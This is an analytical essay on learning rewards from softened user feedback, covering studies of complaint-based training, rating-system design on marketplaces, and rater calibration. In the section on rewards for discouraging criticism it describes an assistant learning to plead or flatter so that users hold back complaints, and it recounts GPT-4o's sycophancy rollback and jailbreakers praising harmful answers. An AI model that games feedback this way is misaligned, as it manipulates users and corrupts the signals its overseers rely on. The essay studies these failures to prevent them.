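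People also find the boundary hard to draw. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every follow-up message in 108 conversations by hand. Their agreement on the exact kind of feedback was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini found only 35.9% of the messages they labelled as feedback, and 61.1% of its flags were correct. Newer models would probably do better, but a labelling model that misses feedback unevenly will still distort the reward. If it catches "this is wrong" and misses "maybe a bit more about Marta?", tactful users' complaints will count for less.

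Liu and colleagues compared two ways to use feedback. One used only its polarity, encouraging answers that users had praised and discouraging those they had criticised. The other used its content by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite each criticised answer to address the user's complaint, then training a smaller model on the rewrites.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns only from users' dissatisfaction. GPT-4 labeled users as dissatisfied in 12% of the conversations in its data and satisfied in 5%. DRIFT pairs each answer a user complained about with a new answer, which the model being trained writes when given the complaint, and treats the new answer as the better one. The team compared this method with SPIN, which uses answers that satisfied users as the better examples.

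Jin and colleagues' main method, RLHI, also rewrites criticised answers, but adds a short description of each user's preferences based on earlier conversations. It then discards rewrites that a separate reward model scores below the original answer.

The table shows results for one model from each study. The first two teams scored WildBench, a set of difficult real requests, in different ways, so their figures cannot be compared.

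| Method | Model trained | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity only, Liu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | WildBench | 26.0 | 24.3 |
| Content of complaints, Liu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench (short questions) | 6.09 | 6.86 |
| Content of complaints, Liu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | WildBench | 26.0 | 23.4 |
| DRIFT, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | 48.7 | 51.7 |
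| SPIN, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | 48.7 | 37.9 |
| RLHI rewrites, Jin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Wins against ChatGPT's original answers | 32.5% | 54.9% |

Polarity alone gave mixed results, since it helped another model, Mistral-7B, on both tests. Using the content of complaints helped with short questions but not with difficult ones. On WildBench, Vicuna did better (28.7) when GPT-4o-mini answered randomly chosen requests afresh, without seeing feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the instructions less closely. A tact-aware reader that looks for hidden complaints everywhere might cause a similar problem.

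Praise can also be misleading for reasons unrelated to courtesy. In conversations from LMSYS, a site where people compare models, the requests that led to praise were slightly worse written and more toxic than average. Many came from users who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and praised harmful answers to encourage more of them. Treating this praise as a reward would teach the model to go along with such attempts.

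DRIFT's success and SPIN's decline don't show that users' praise was insincere. SPIN did even worse, falling to 25.9, when Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on data that GPT-4 had scored, with no polite users involved. They attribute the decline to SPIN's reliance on a fixed set of good answers, which gives a weaker signal as training goes on.

Complaints are probably still safer evidence than approval when some users are tactful, since people have little reason to fake them. Training on complaints avoids most false approval, but it cannot teach a model about faults that users don't mention. For example, if a user asks only for a tighter ending to a speech about Marta, the original is labeled "worse" and the model's revision "better". Both versions could be about anybody, so the model doesn't learn to make the speech specific to her.

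RLHI has the same limitation, but its user descriptions might help. They could record that a particular user calls everything "good", which is the sort of information a reader needs to account for tact. The published study used them to describe tastes, such as a preference for short or expert answers, and did not test whether they could capture tact.

RLHI's gains seem to depend on more than the users' words. Without a reward model to filter out bad rewrites, the improvement shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5 on the team's user-based test and from 17.7 to 3.3 on standard tests. The team also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, but kept the users' original messages, so a complaint could end up attached to an answer the user had never seen. Even so, ten people who compared answers preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the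 time.

### Rewards for discouraging criticism

So far, the amount of softening has depended on the user and the situation. It can also depend on the assistant's answer. If $r(y)$ is what the user privately thinks answer $y$ is worth, and $b(y)$ is how much kinder her feedback is than her opinion, the learned reward is

$$\hat{r}(y) = r(y) + b(y)$$

Training can increase the total inferred reward by improving the answer or by making people more reluctant to criticise it. Suppose an assistant introduces a generic speech with "I put my heart into this one, and I really hope you love it!" The user thinks the speech is worth 4 but replies as though it were worth 8. She thinks a better speech without the plea is worth 6 and replies as though it were worth 7. The system learns to prefer the worse speech with the plea. Training reinforces whatever tends to come before approval, so this can happen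 without any plan to manipulate the user.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed how training amplifies a trait that a reward happens to favour. In their idealised version of training, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta \hat{r}}$, where $\hat{r}$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. They proved that a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with this multiplier among the original model's answers.

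Their result can be applied to pleading. Suppose that a share $p$ of the original answers contain a plea, that each of these earns $\Delta$ more reward than an answer without one, and that rewards don't otherwise differ. The new share $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\beta\Delta}$$

If one answer in ten contains a plea and the advantage is half a point, the share of answers with a plea rises to about 15% when $\beta$ is 1 and 45% when $\beta$ is 4. A bias too small to notice in individual ratings can therefore change how a system usually behaves.

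Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with users' false beliefs, not pleas or softened criticism. They traced this agreement to comparisons in which raters favour answers that agree with the user, and found in experiments that learned rewards were often higher for agreement. Their remedy is to subtract from the reward the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing. A similar penalty for discouraging criticism would require a way to recognise when an assistant does so. An open plea is easy to spot, but an assistant could also make criticism awkward by crediting the speech to the user's "wonderful notes" or by asking "Did I capture everything you love about Marta?"

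The log-based methods may not detect when a plea has suppressed a complaint. If the user writes thanks instead, WildReward records satisfaction, and if the user writes nothing, there is no follow-up message to label. DRIFT would also miss the bad answer, because it learns only from answers that people complained about.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

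The episode shows that training partly on users' approval can go wrong in a widely used product, but it does not isolate the effect of politeness, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and many users may have sincerely enjoyed the flattery. Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down also requires less tact than putting a complaint into words. No published study appears to have tested whether a system trained on typed feedback learns to get gentler criticism for equally bad work.

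## Asking for feedback so that less of it is softened

A developer who controls how people give feedback can try to get plainer answers instead of decoding softened ones afterwards. She can change who asks, the question, whether anyone can trace the answer to the person who gave it, and what she records besides words. The best experiments on these choices come from marketplaces and aid programmes, where the answer often affects somebody's livelihood, so their effect sizes are only a rough guide to AI feedback.

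### Who asks

The easiest change is to stop telling people whose work they are judging. Shenoy and Lybbert, in *Implementer Identity Effects in Program Evaluation*, tested this with farmers in Bihar, India. Four local charities had spent two years promoting pulses, such as lentils, with subsidized seed and training. The researchers then measured how much seed farmers would buy without the subsidy. They introduced the exercise in half the sessions as an evaluation of the charity's work, and in the other half as a study of whether people in the region wanted to grow pulses. Everyone knew that the charity would supply the seed, so mentioning the evaluation revealed nothing new about the seed's quality.

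The programme had gone badly, partly because of the weather, and it reduced demand for seed in the villages that received it. Mentioning the evaluation made the estimated drop 66% smaller. Farmers who said they had benefited from the programme asked for 20% to 25% more seed when they heard that the charity was being evaluated.

The farmers did this with their own money at stake. Each farmer stated how much she would buy at every price on a list. The researchers then drew one price at random and let her buy the amount she had stated for that price, and hardly anyone backed out.

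Across all the farmers, though, naming the charity lowered demand by nearly 10%, probably because it reminded them of a disappointing programme. A developer who announces "our new model" could likewise raise some ratings and lower others, and she would not know how much to correct each one, so it is safer not to say whose model it is.

A company can easily show paid raters two answers in random order without revealing which model wrote which. Few of the drivers in Bangalore preferred the blurry video until an interviewer said it was playing on her own player. Chatbot users know whose product they are using, but the company can still avoid telling them which version is new. Raters may also have a right to know who will receive their data, and a company can tell them this while still concealing which output is its own.

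Hiring a neutral third party to ask for feedback reduces softening further, because the person who hears the criticism has no stake in it. The Bihar experiment does not show how much this adds, since the researchers ran both kinds of session themselves. For ordinary chatbot users it is probably not worth the money, because recent experiments found that people rated a computer little more kindly when they gave the rating on that same computer. It makes more sense for a driver rating the app that assigns her jobs. She would have to believe that the third party is independent, and the company would have to give up the ability to trace a complaint to a particular job.

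Another way to invite criticism is to show people that others have already complained. In *You Can Always Do Better!*, Vashistha, Okeke and colleagues (2018) showed participants comments about a product, seemingly written by people like them. Participants who saw criticism gave lower ratings and more criticism than those who saw no comments, while those who saw praise became more positive.

This helps a designer who wants a list of faults, but it is less helpful for reward inference because the comments moved answers in both directions and nobody knew what the participants privately thought. A user who reads that other people found the assistant's speeches generic may feel free to admit that she thought so too, or she may just repeat their criticism.

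Criticism does not always influence others so easily. The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* summarises a randomised experiment on a site where users voted on content. Positive influence made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, while users tended to correct negative influence. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings* concludes that people follow earlier praise but stay sceptical of earlier criticism. Perhaps critical comments worked better for Vashistha and colleagues because they relieved some of the pressure participants felt to please the researchers. A developer can use such comments to discover problems, but she should not treat ratings that users give after reading them as measurements. She should also hide the average rating until a user has submitted a rating.

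### Anonymity and delay

Airbnb's old review system gave guests a reason to be careful. It published a guest's review as soon as she submitted it, so a host who had not yet reviewed her could read it first and retaliate if it was critical. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) compares this system with one that hid each review until both parties had written one or a fixed time had passed.

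*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that guests' average rating fell by only 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star. But the delay removed some false kindness and some spite, and these effects partly cancel in the average. In relative terms, guests wrote reviews containing negative text 12% more often, and hosts did so 17% more often. Meanwhile, guests' one-star ratings fell by 31%, because guests could no longer take revenge for a bad review they had just read.

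When guests and hosts couldn't see each other's reviews before writing their own, guests left about 2% more reviews and hosts 10% more, partly because they were curious about what the other had written. Even so, Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in adverse selection, which here means guests booking poor listings that they could not recognise beforehand. The reviews were more candid, but not by enough to detectably improve what people booked.

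Fear of retaliation is only one reason reviewers soften criticism. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied Upwork, a freelancing site that already revealed both sides' public reviews at the same time. For a while, the site also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave that worker four or more stars out of five. Employers almost never rated a worker well in private and poorly in public.

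After ten months the site began to publish averages of the private ratings in batches, so workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The private ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written feedback hardly changed. Fear of angry workers alone should not have caused this rise. Employers apparently did not want to damage a worker's prospects, even anonymously.

Both motives are weaker for most chatbot users. A chatbot can't write a review that discourages future hosts from accepting the user, and a low score does not obviously lead to anyone losing a job. Filippas and colleagues note that ratings are more spread out where the relationship is less personal, as with products on Amazon, and rating an assistant is probably closer to that than to rating a host. Simultaneous review had a small effect on Airbnb's average rating, and I expect an even smaller effect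 on ordinary chatbot feedback.

The comparison with Airbnb is closer when the system, or whoever reads the log, has some power over the user. Students may soften their comments on a program that is about to grade their essays, and employees may soften theirs on a tool their manager chose. The developer can then use delay as well as anonymity, for instance by asking students about the program once their grades are final. If people worry about hurting somebody, it may help to tell them that nobody's pay depends on their answer, provided this is true.

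If comments are anonymous, the developer can't tell which ones came from the same person, so she can't learn that this person calls everything "good". A random code that links a user's comments to each other, but not to a name, keeps most of that information, though in a team of three everybody will recognise the wording anyway. Delay means the system learns later, and a second channel for private answers makes the form longer. According to Upwork's *How to view and share your feedback from clients*, the company no longer asks clients for private feedback, as part of a simpler form.

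### What to ask

Here is how the user who got a generic speech for Marta might answer four kinds of question. The answers are invented.

| Question | Her answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Any comments? | "Not bad, maybe the ending could be a little tighter" | The main fault |
| How many stars? | Four out of five | Every fault |
| Which of these two drafts is better? | The one with a story about Marta | Whether either is good enough |
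| What is the worst thing about it? | "There isn't much about Marta" | How much this matters |

Star ratings are quick to give, but their meaning can change over time. On Upwork the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85% in six years, and Filippas and colleagues estimate that more than half of the rise in scores came from laxer standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Written comments held their meaning better, although they may have become kinder too.

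Labels can make a scale harder to inflate. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, analysed a randomised trial in which a large freelance site added a question to the form clients fill in after a job and varied its wording. With a numerical scale, 80.6% of freelancers got the top score. With verbal scales, whose top answers were phrases such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired", at most 35.8% got the top answer on any version.

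Garg and Johari's explanation is that people dislike feeling dishonest. Once five stars has come to mean "fine", a client can give a mediocre freelancer five stars without really lying, but calling him the best they have ever hired would be a lie.

Clients were up to 30.8% more likely to rehire a freelancer after giving the top verbal answer than after giving the top number. This is better evidence of accuracy than a lower share of top marks, since a harsh scale could be as uninformative as a generous one. Any stricter top category should produce part of this difference. But in simulations based on the trial, the verbal scales also let a site rank freelancers correctly from fewer ratings, and the choice of words mattered more than the number of points attached to each. The main drawback is that the new answers can't be compared with years of old star ratings, and a developer has to recheck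 the labels in every language.

Forced comparisons deal with kindness differently. Suppose a rater privately values drafts $A$ and $B$ at $r_A$ and $r_B$, and adds $b_A$ and $b_B$ out of kindness. The difference between her two expressed values is

$$(r_A + b_A) - (r_B + b_B) = (r_A - r_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

If she is equally kind about both drafts, the last bracket is zero and only her real preference remains. For example, a rater who values the drafts at 3 and 5 and adds four points to each will score them 7 and 9, so $B$ is still two points ahead.

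The cancellation fails whenever her kindness differs between the drafts. If she feels sorry for whoever wrote the worse one and adds four points to $A$ but only one to $B$, she expresses 7 and 6, so the worse draft scores higher. The same thing happens if one draft belongs to the interviewer or comes with a plea such as "I put my heart into this one", or if different people judge the two drafts, because a kind rater's 7 for $A$ is higher than a blunt rater's 5 for $B$. So the same person has to see both drafts, without pleas or names, and she should have to choose between them.

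A comparison also needs a zero point. Adding the option "neither, I would write my own" roughly sets one, because a user who picks it values both drafts less than writing her own. Comparisons require a second draft, which means more computation for the system and more reading for the user.

Requiring critics to name the worst fault reduces their need to be tactful, because naming one no longer implies that they disliked the work. It should also bring out complaints that polite people leave unsaid, which decoding their feedback cannot recover. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the requirement brings out these complaints or improves a learned reward.

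If users are required to name a fault in a speech, one who loves it has to invent a fault, and a tactful one can still choose something minor, such as the ending. The developer should therefore ask how much the fault matters, and should treat a required complaint as evidence about which feature to improve first rather than as evidence against the speech.

### What people do, and when they do nothing

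Behaviour seems harder to soften than words, although the farmers in Bihar softened theirs by changing what they bought. A more common problem is that the same action can mean several things, so the choice of which action to reward determines what a system learns.

*What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) compared three rewards for Sota, a 28-centimetre robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters, the robot chose between slow, normal and fast speech, and between concise and detailed answers. It used Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible success rates for each setting, draws one rate at random from each range, and uses the setting with the highest draw. This favours promising settings while still occasionally trying uncertain ones.

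For about a third of the encounters, success meant a rating of 6 or 7 out of 7. For another third, it meant that the visitor ended with thanks or a goodbye. For the rest, it meant that the conversation lasted at least two turns. Researchers watching by video judged the two behavioural measures.

| Speech setting | Ended with thanks or goodbye | At least two turns |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, concise | 58 of 148 (39%) | 55 of 99 (56%) |
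| Fast, concise | 44 of 114 (39%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Normal, detailed | 38 of 105 (36%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Slow, concise | 32 of 96 (33%) | 118 of 198 (60%) |
| Slow, detailed | 0 of 9 | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Fast, detailed | 0 of 8 | 70 of 117 (60%) |

Fast, detailed speech never produced a proper ending, yet it tied for best at keeping people talking. When ratings were the reward, the robot settled on normal speed, and concise answers at that speed succeeded most often (63.3%). Normal, concise speech was only four points behind the top styles on the two-turn measure, a gap that could easily be chance, so an operator who chose it would have done reasonably well on all three measures.

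None of the rewards clearly measures the visitors' real opinion. Song and colleagues set the threshold for a successful rating at 6 because scores in their earlier field studies had been so positive that counting a 5 would have made most encounters successes. A higher threshold helps if all visitors inflate their ratings by about the same amount, but it misses successes with visitors who use "5" to mean "good". Rewarding thanks and goodbyes is a worse way to measure opinion because it rewards courtesy directly, so an encounter in which the visitor thanks the robot counts as a success even if the visitor then walks off in the wrong direction.

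The two-turn measure has the opposite problem. Someone who asks again may be interested, or may not have understood the first answer. With a writing assistant, a repeated request is good evidence of failure when the user rewords it, but much weaker evidence when she is asking for another joke.

Edits carry more detail. If the user replaces half of the speech before saving it, her changes show what she wanted, and she did not word them to please anyone. But edits are misleading at the extremes, since people leave both perfect and hopeless drafts alone. Some edits also correct details the assistant couldn't have known, such as the name of Marta's dog. Abandonment is ambiguous too, because the user may have given up, or she may have copied the speech and gone to the party. Recording whether she copied it would help distinguish the two.

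Silence is the most common behaviour, and the best-known attempt to use it comes from eBay. The median seller had 100% positive feedback, and even the seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%, so the official score barely distinguished sellers from one another. Yet more sales led to a dispute than to negative feedback. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reasoned that many unhappy buyers say nothing, so they divided each seller's positive reviews by total sales instead of total reviews.

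Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive reviews and one negative. Both score 99% when positive reviews are divided by all reviews, the usual method. If one made 125 sales and the other 200, dividing by sales instead gives them 79% and 50%. Nosko and Tadelis then ran an experiment in which a random group of eBay buyers saw search results that favoured sellers who did well on this kind of measure. Those buyers were more likely to come back to eBay.

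Airbnb instead tried to get more guests to leave reviews by offering some of them a $25 coupon. The coupon raised review rates by more than half, and the share of five-star reviews fell by eight percentage points, so the missing reviews had been less positive on average. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022), the later and fuller analysis, makes the experiment look less successful. According to Fradkin's summary of the paper, the extra reviews were more negative but less closely related to quality than unprompted ones, and the matches between guests and listings got worse. It may therefore be better to take silence into account than to pay people for reviews.

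Users' silence is harder to interpret with an assistant than on eBay. Hardly anyone reacts to a currency conversion, however good it is, and some people never rate anything. Dividing thumbs-up by all answers would make a model look worse if it got more routine questions. The ratio is most useful when the developer randomly assigns users to two versions, because quiet users and routine questions should then be spread evenly between them.

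### A rewritten form

Suppose the assistant ends the retirement speech with "I really hope you love it! How did our new writing model do?", followed by five stars and a box for comments. This pleads, announces who has a stake, and offers a scale on which four stars can mean anything. A better version would appear on a separate page, with two drafts in random order and the note "We store your answers without your name." It would then ask:

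1. Which draft would you rather read out? (First, second, or neither, I would write my own)
2. How does that draft compare with other speeches you have heard? (The best I've heard, better than most, about average, worse than most)
3. What would you change first? Please name something even if you like the draft.
4. How much would that change matter? (I wouldn't use the draft without it, it would help, hardly at all)

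Anyone who answers "neither" would skip the second question and answer the last two about the better draft. Nobody has tested this combination of questions. Answering them takes longer than clicking on a star, so the developer should show them to a random sample of users and count how many ignore them. With the user's permission, the developer should also compare the chosen draft with the version the user finally saves. If the user says that her change would hardly matter but then adds three paragraphs about Marta, those paragraphs are better evidence of what she wanted.

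## Calibrating raters and testing the correction

A better form will reduce tact, but some raters will still be kinder than others. A developer can't separate tact from opinion using ordinary comments alone, but can measure how raters differ in kindness by having them all judge anchor items of known quality.

### Fitting a rater's habits and inverting them

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose anchors that cover the whole range of quality. For example, several people could score a set of retirement speeches in confidence, and the developer could keep the ones they agreed about.
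2. Mix the anchors into the ordinary work without marking them, and have each rater score or comment on them.
3. For each rater, fit a rule that predicts her score from the known quality.
4. Invert the rule so that it gives quality from her score, and apply it to her ordinary feedback.
5. Check the corrected scores on anchors that played no part in step 3.

Suppose two people each try a different writing assistant and score its speeches from 1 to 5. Their average scores on the anchors are as follows.

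| Known quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactful rater | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Blunt rater | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The blunt rater's scores equal the quality $q$. The tactful rater's scores $y$ follow a straight line, which the developer can invert:

$$y = 2.5 + 0.5q \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{q} = \frac{y - 2.5}{0.5} = 2y - 5$$

The tactful rater then gives her assistant an average of 4.0, and the blunt rater gives his 3.5. The correction lowers her average to 3.0 and leaves his at 3.5, so his assistant was better.

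The correction also magnifies noise. If changes in mood shift the tactful rater's scores by 0.4 points, they shift her corrected scores by 0.8, and she would have to rate four times as many speeches to average the noise back down. If the form accepts only whole stars, she has only three ratings for five levels of quality, and calibration can't restore the lost detail.

A few anchors aren't enough to estimate the line precisely. With one anchor at each level and noise of 0.4 points, the 95% confidence interval for her slope runs from about 0.25 to 0.75. Even if the developer knew exactly how she scores an average speech, her 5.0 could then mean anything from 4.3 to 7.0, although the scale ends at 5. Forty anchors, eight at each level, would narrow the range to between 4.7 and 5.4.

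The same procedure works for words. Comments on 20 poor anchors and 20 good ones would show how often each rater says "not bad" about each kind of speech, so the developer would no longer have to guess these rates to interpret the phrase. Raters will also write phrases they never used for an anchor. To handle these, a language model could score each comment, and the developer would then calibrate the scores like star ratings.

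### Anchors in machine translation

Meta's translation researchers needed anchors because people who judge Hindi translations usually can't judge Zulu ones, and each group has its own standards. All of the evaluators in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) knew English, so besides judging translations for their own language, they scored the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences. Each pair consisted of a machine translation and a human one, and earlier evaluators had agreed on its score.

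The team corrected scores by a simple shift. If an evaluator averaged 3.2 on anchors with an agreed average of 3.0, the team would subtract 0.2 from all of that evaluator's other scores. In the study itself, they calculated one shift for each language pair. Before correction, translation from Hindi into English ranked first of 14 languages and Portuguese fifth. Afterwards, Hindi ranked third and Portuguese second, which fits the much larger amount of Portuguese training data.

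Licht and colleagues had no true scores to check against, so they used BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The shift raised the correlation with BLEU from 0.797 to 0.854, while a version that also adjusted the slope raised it to 0.839. BLEU is a poor measure of quality, as the team acknowledged, so the small gap between the two versions isn't good evidence of which is better.

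Later projects kept the method. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) had every evaluator score the same anchors, and *SeamlessM4T* (2023) mixed anchors into the evaluators' ordinary work.

Shifting or rescaling a rater's scores can't correct some habits. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, compared annotators who had scored the same translations from 0 to 100. One never scored below 52, and another gave only five different scores, from 83 to 87. The usual adjustment subtracts each annotator's average and divides by the standard deviation. For the second annotator, this would turn one point, perhaps six pixels on the slider, into a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. The adjustment corrects the average and the spread, but it can't show whether such a small difference was meaningful.

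Anchors also take raters' time. The median English–Japanese annotator scored 100 anchors and 800 other sentences, so one rating in nine was for calibration. For English–Chinese it was one in 37, because the annotators stayed longer. Calibration is therefore easier to justify for a permanent team than for temporary raters who score only a few speeches.

### Cut-points and severity

A linear model assumes that each extra star means the same amount to a rater. Ordinal models drop this assumption by treating the rater's opinion as a point on a continuous scale, which she divides into the available answers at her own cut-points.

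Suppose two raters privately score speeches out of ten, then report their opinions on a five-star form. The blunt rater's stars go up at private scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the tactful rater's at 0.5, 1, 4 and 7. A speech that both privately score at 3 gets two stars from the blunt rater and three from the tactful one. The tactful rater's three stars cover every opinion from 1 to 4, so a good model will infer that range instead of a falsely exact value.

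Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, estimate the quality of the work and the habits of the raters together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used this version:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log odds that rater $j$ gives output $n$ the score $k$ instead of the score just below it. $\theta_n$ is the quality of the output, and $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on criterion $i$, such as accuracy. $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_{jk}$ is her own threshold for score $k$. If a rater of average severity is equally likely to give a speech three or four stars, a rater with the same thresholds will choose four stars over three 73% of the time if her severity is −1 and 27% of the time if it is +1.

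Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to OpenAI data in which 15 people had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. T5, which had learned from examples, had the highest raw average of the summarization models. After correction, two models trained on human feedback, one of which had been scored by severe raters, moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people.

The new order is tentative. The researchers fitted each system separately because they could not estimate a version that included the system as a factor, so the corrected scales may not be comparable across systems. They had no independent measure of quality and call the work a proof of concept.

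Rasch models need raters to score some of the same items, but they don't always need anchors of known quality. If interns and their director judge only each other's speeches, the model can't separate the interns' kindness from the director's talent. If everyone also scores a few of the same speeches, the model can estimate which raters are kinder than others. But if all the raters inflate their scores equally, only an anchor of known quality will reveal it.

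A negative severity $\rho_j$ could reflect tact, but it could equally reflect low standards or a habit of giving high marks. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common versions of the model also treat a rater's severity as the same for every subject and throughout the sequence of ratings. If a tactful rater is lenient only with colleagues, correcting for severity with one number would leave colleagues' scores too high and make everyone else's too low. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels also shift with the rater's state while she works. Developers can look for such shifts by spreading anchors through the session instead of putting them all at the start.

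Comparisons with graded answers can have cut-points too. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes reward models that learn from data how large a difference each level of preference represents. All raters share the same cut-points in its framework, so a rater who says "slightly better" to soften a loss would still need her own.

### Raters with few anchors

Most raters will have judged too few anchors for a reliable fit. Partial pooling handles this by blending each rater's own estimate with the average for everyone:

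$$\hat{\theta}_j = \omega_j\,\hat{\theta}_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\hat{\theta}_{\text{average}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

$\theta_j$ is any of rater $j$'s habits, such as her slope, $\tau^2$ is the variance of that habit across raters, and $V_j$ is the variance of the estimate made from her own anchor ratings. Suppose slopes average 0.9 across raters, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With five anchors, the tactful rater's estimated slope of 0.5 gets 71% of the weight, and the blended slope is 0.61. With 40 anchors, the blended slope is 0.52.

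Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested this on 1,394 people from PRISM, an international dataset of chatbot ratings. PRISM has no anchors, so Raj used a reward model's prediction as a stand-in for quality and fitted how each person's scores varied with it. The table gives the typical error in predicting scores held out from the fit.

| Method | Error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.5 |
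| A separate line for each rater | 23.7 |
| Partial pooling | 23.3 |

Partial pooling reduced the error by 8.6%. Most of that reduction came from learning whether a person generally scores high or low, since pooling only the offsets gave 7.5% and pooling only the slopes gave 0.7%. The reduction was still 7.6% when Raj fitted each person's earlier scores and predicted the later ones.

With fewer than five ratings per person, fitting one line for everybody was safer. Separate lines needed 20 ratings per person to do as well. Age, region and education were no substitute for a person's own ratings. Of six characteristics, only gender was reliably linked to people's rating habits, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

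Pooling made predictions worse for 28% of people. It pulls unusual raters towards the average, especially those who have given few ratings. If tactful people are rare and mostly new, the method will treat them as ordinary raters and overestimate how much they like what they praise. Pooling also barely helped on a dataset of ordered preferences, where the gain was 0.5% instead of the 18% forecast from the method's assumptions. A model of such data probably needs cut-points.

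Raj's target was the score each person gave, and the data included no record of what people privately thought. The results show that scoring habits are stable enough to learn, but not that removing them gives a developer a better estimate of people's real opinions. If everyone in PRISM scored a little too kindly, the reward model learned that bias too.

### When people judge the anchors differently

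Survey researchers have more experience with the assumptions behind anchors. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election, yet the Mexican respondents reported having less say than the Chinese respondents did.

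Participants also rated anchoring vignettes about five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. The vignettes ranged from Alison, whose preferred candidate is about to win an election on the issue, to Moses, who can't vote and suffers in silence. About 40% of the Chinese participants rated their own say below Moses's. When King and colleagues compared participants' self-ratings with their vignette ratings, the order of the two countries reversed.

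The simplest version of the method replaces each person's answer with its position among their own ratings of the vignettes, so it needs no fitted line. In the speech example, the tactful rater's 4.0 equals her score for the middle anchor, while the blunt rater's 3.5 falls between his scores for the middle anchor and the next one up. The assistant he rated therefore ranks higher, as it did before.

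One of the method's two assumptions is vignette equivalence, which means that everyone perceives an anchor in the same way, apart from random error. Taste can break this assumption. If a user loves sentimental speeches and the panel that scored the anchors does not, her high scores will look like leniency and the correction will remove a real preference. Anchors with plain defects, such as the wrong name or a missing ending, are safer than anchors that differ in style.

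Response consistency means that raters use the scale in the same way for the anchors as for the real work. Tact is particularly likely to break this assumption. A rater has no reason to spare the feelings of whoever wrote an anonymous sample, so she may score it bluntly and then be kind about her colleague's speech. The line fitted to her anchor scores would show no tact, so the developer would not correct for her kindness. To prevent this, the anchors need the same apparent author and the same consequences as the real work. One way to do this without deceiving the rater is to use old drafts by the same colleague, with the colleague's permission, after other people have scored them in confidence.

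Economists later tested both assumptions on older English people's reports of their cognitive and physical functioning and rejected both, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for cognition. Peracchi and Rossetti (2013) proposed a joint test of the two assumptions. *Specification and testing of hierarchical ordered response models* offers simple tests of each assumption separately and of both together.

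*Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, by Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues, has the most useful design for studying tact. Members of an internet panel described and rated their own health. In a later interview, they rated vignettes that were in fact their own descriptions. If people use the scale consistently, the two sets of ratings should match.

A developer could have people comment on a colleague's speech and then, some weeks later, score the same speech with the names changed and no author given. The drop in score would estimate their tact. Some people will have changed their minds in the meantime, so a second group should score the speech again with the author's name still on it.

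### Testing against private opinions

If a correction predicts a rater's scores on new items, it has captured her rating habits but may not recover her opinions. To test whether it does, the developer needs ratings she had little reason to soften, either private ones or ratings of work whose author she doesn't know. For example, a developer could have used Upwork's private ratings to test a correction of its public ones.

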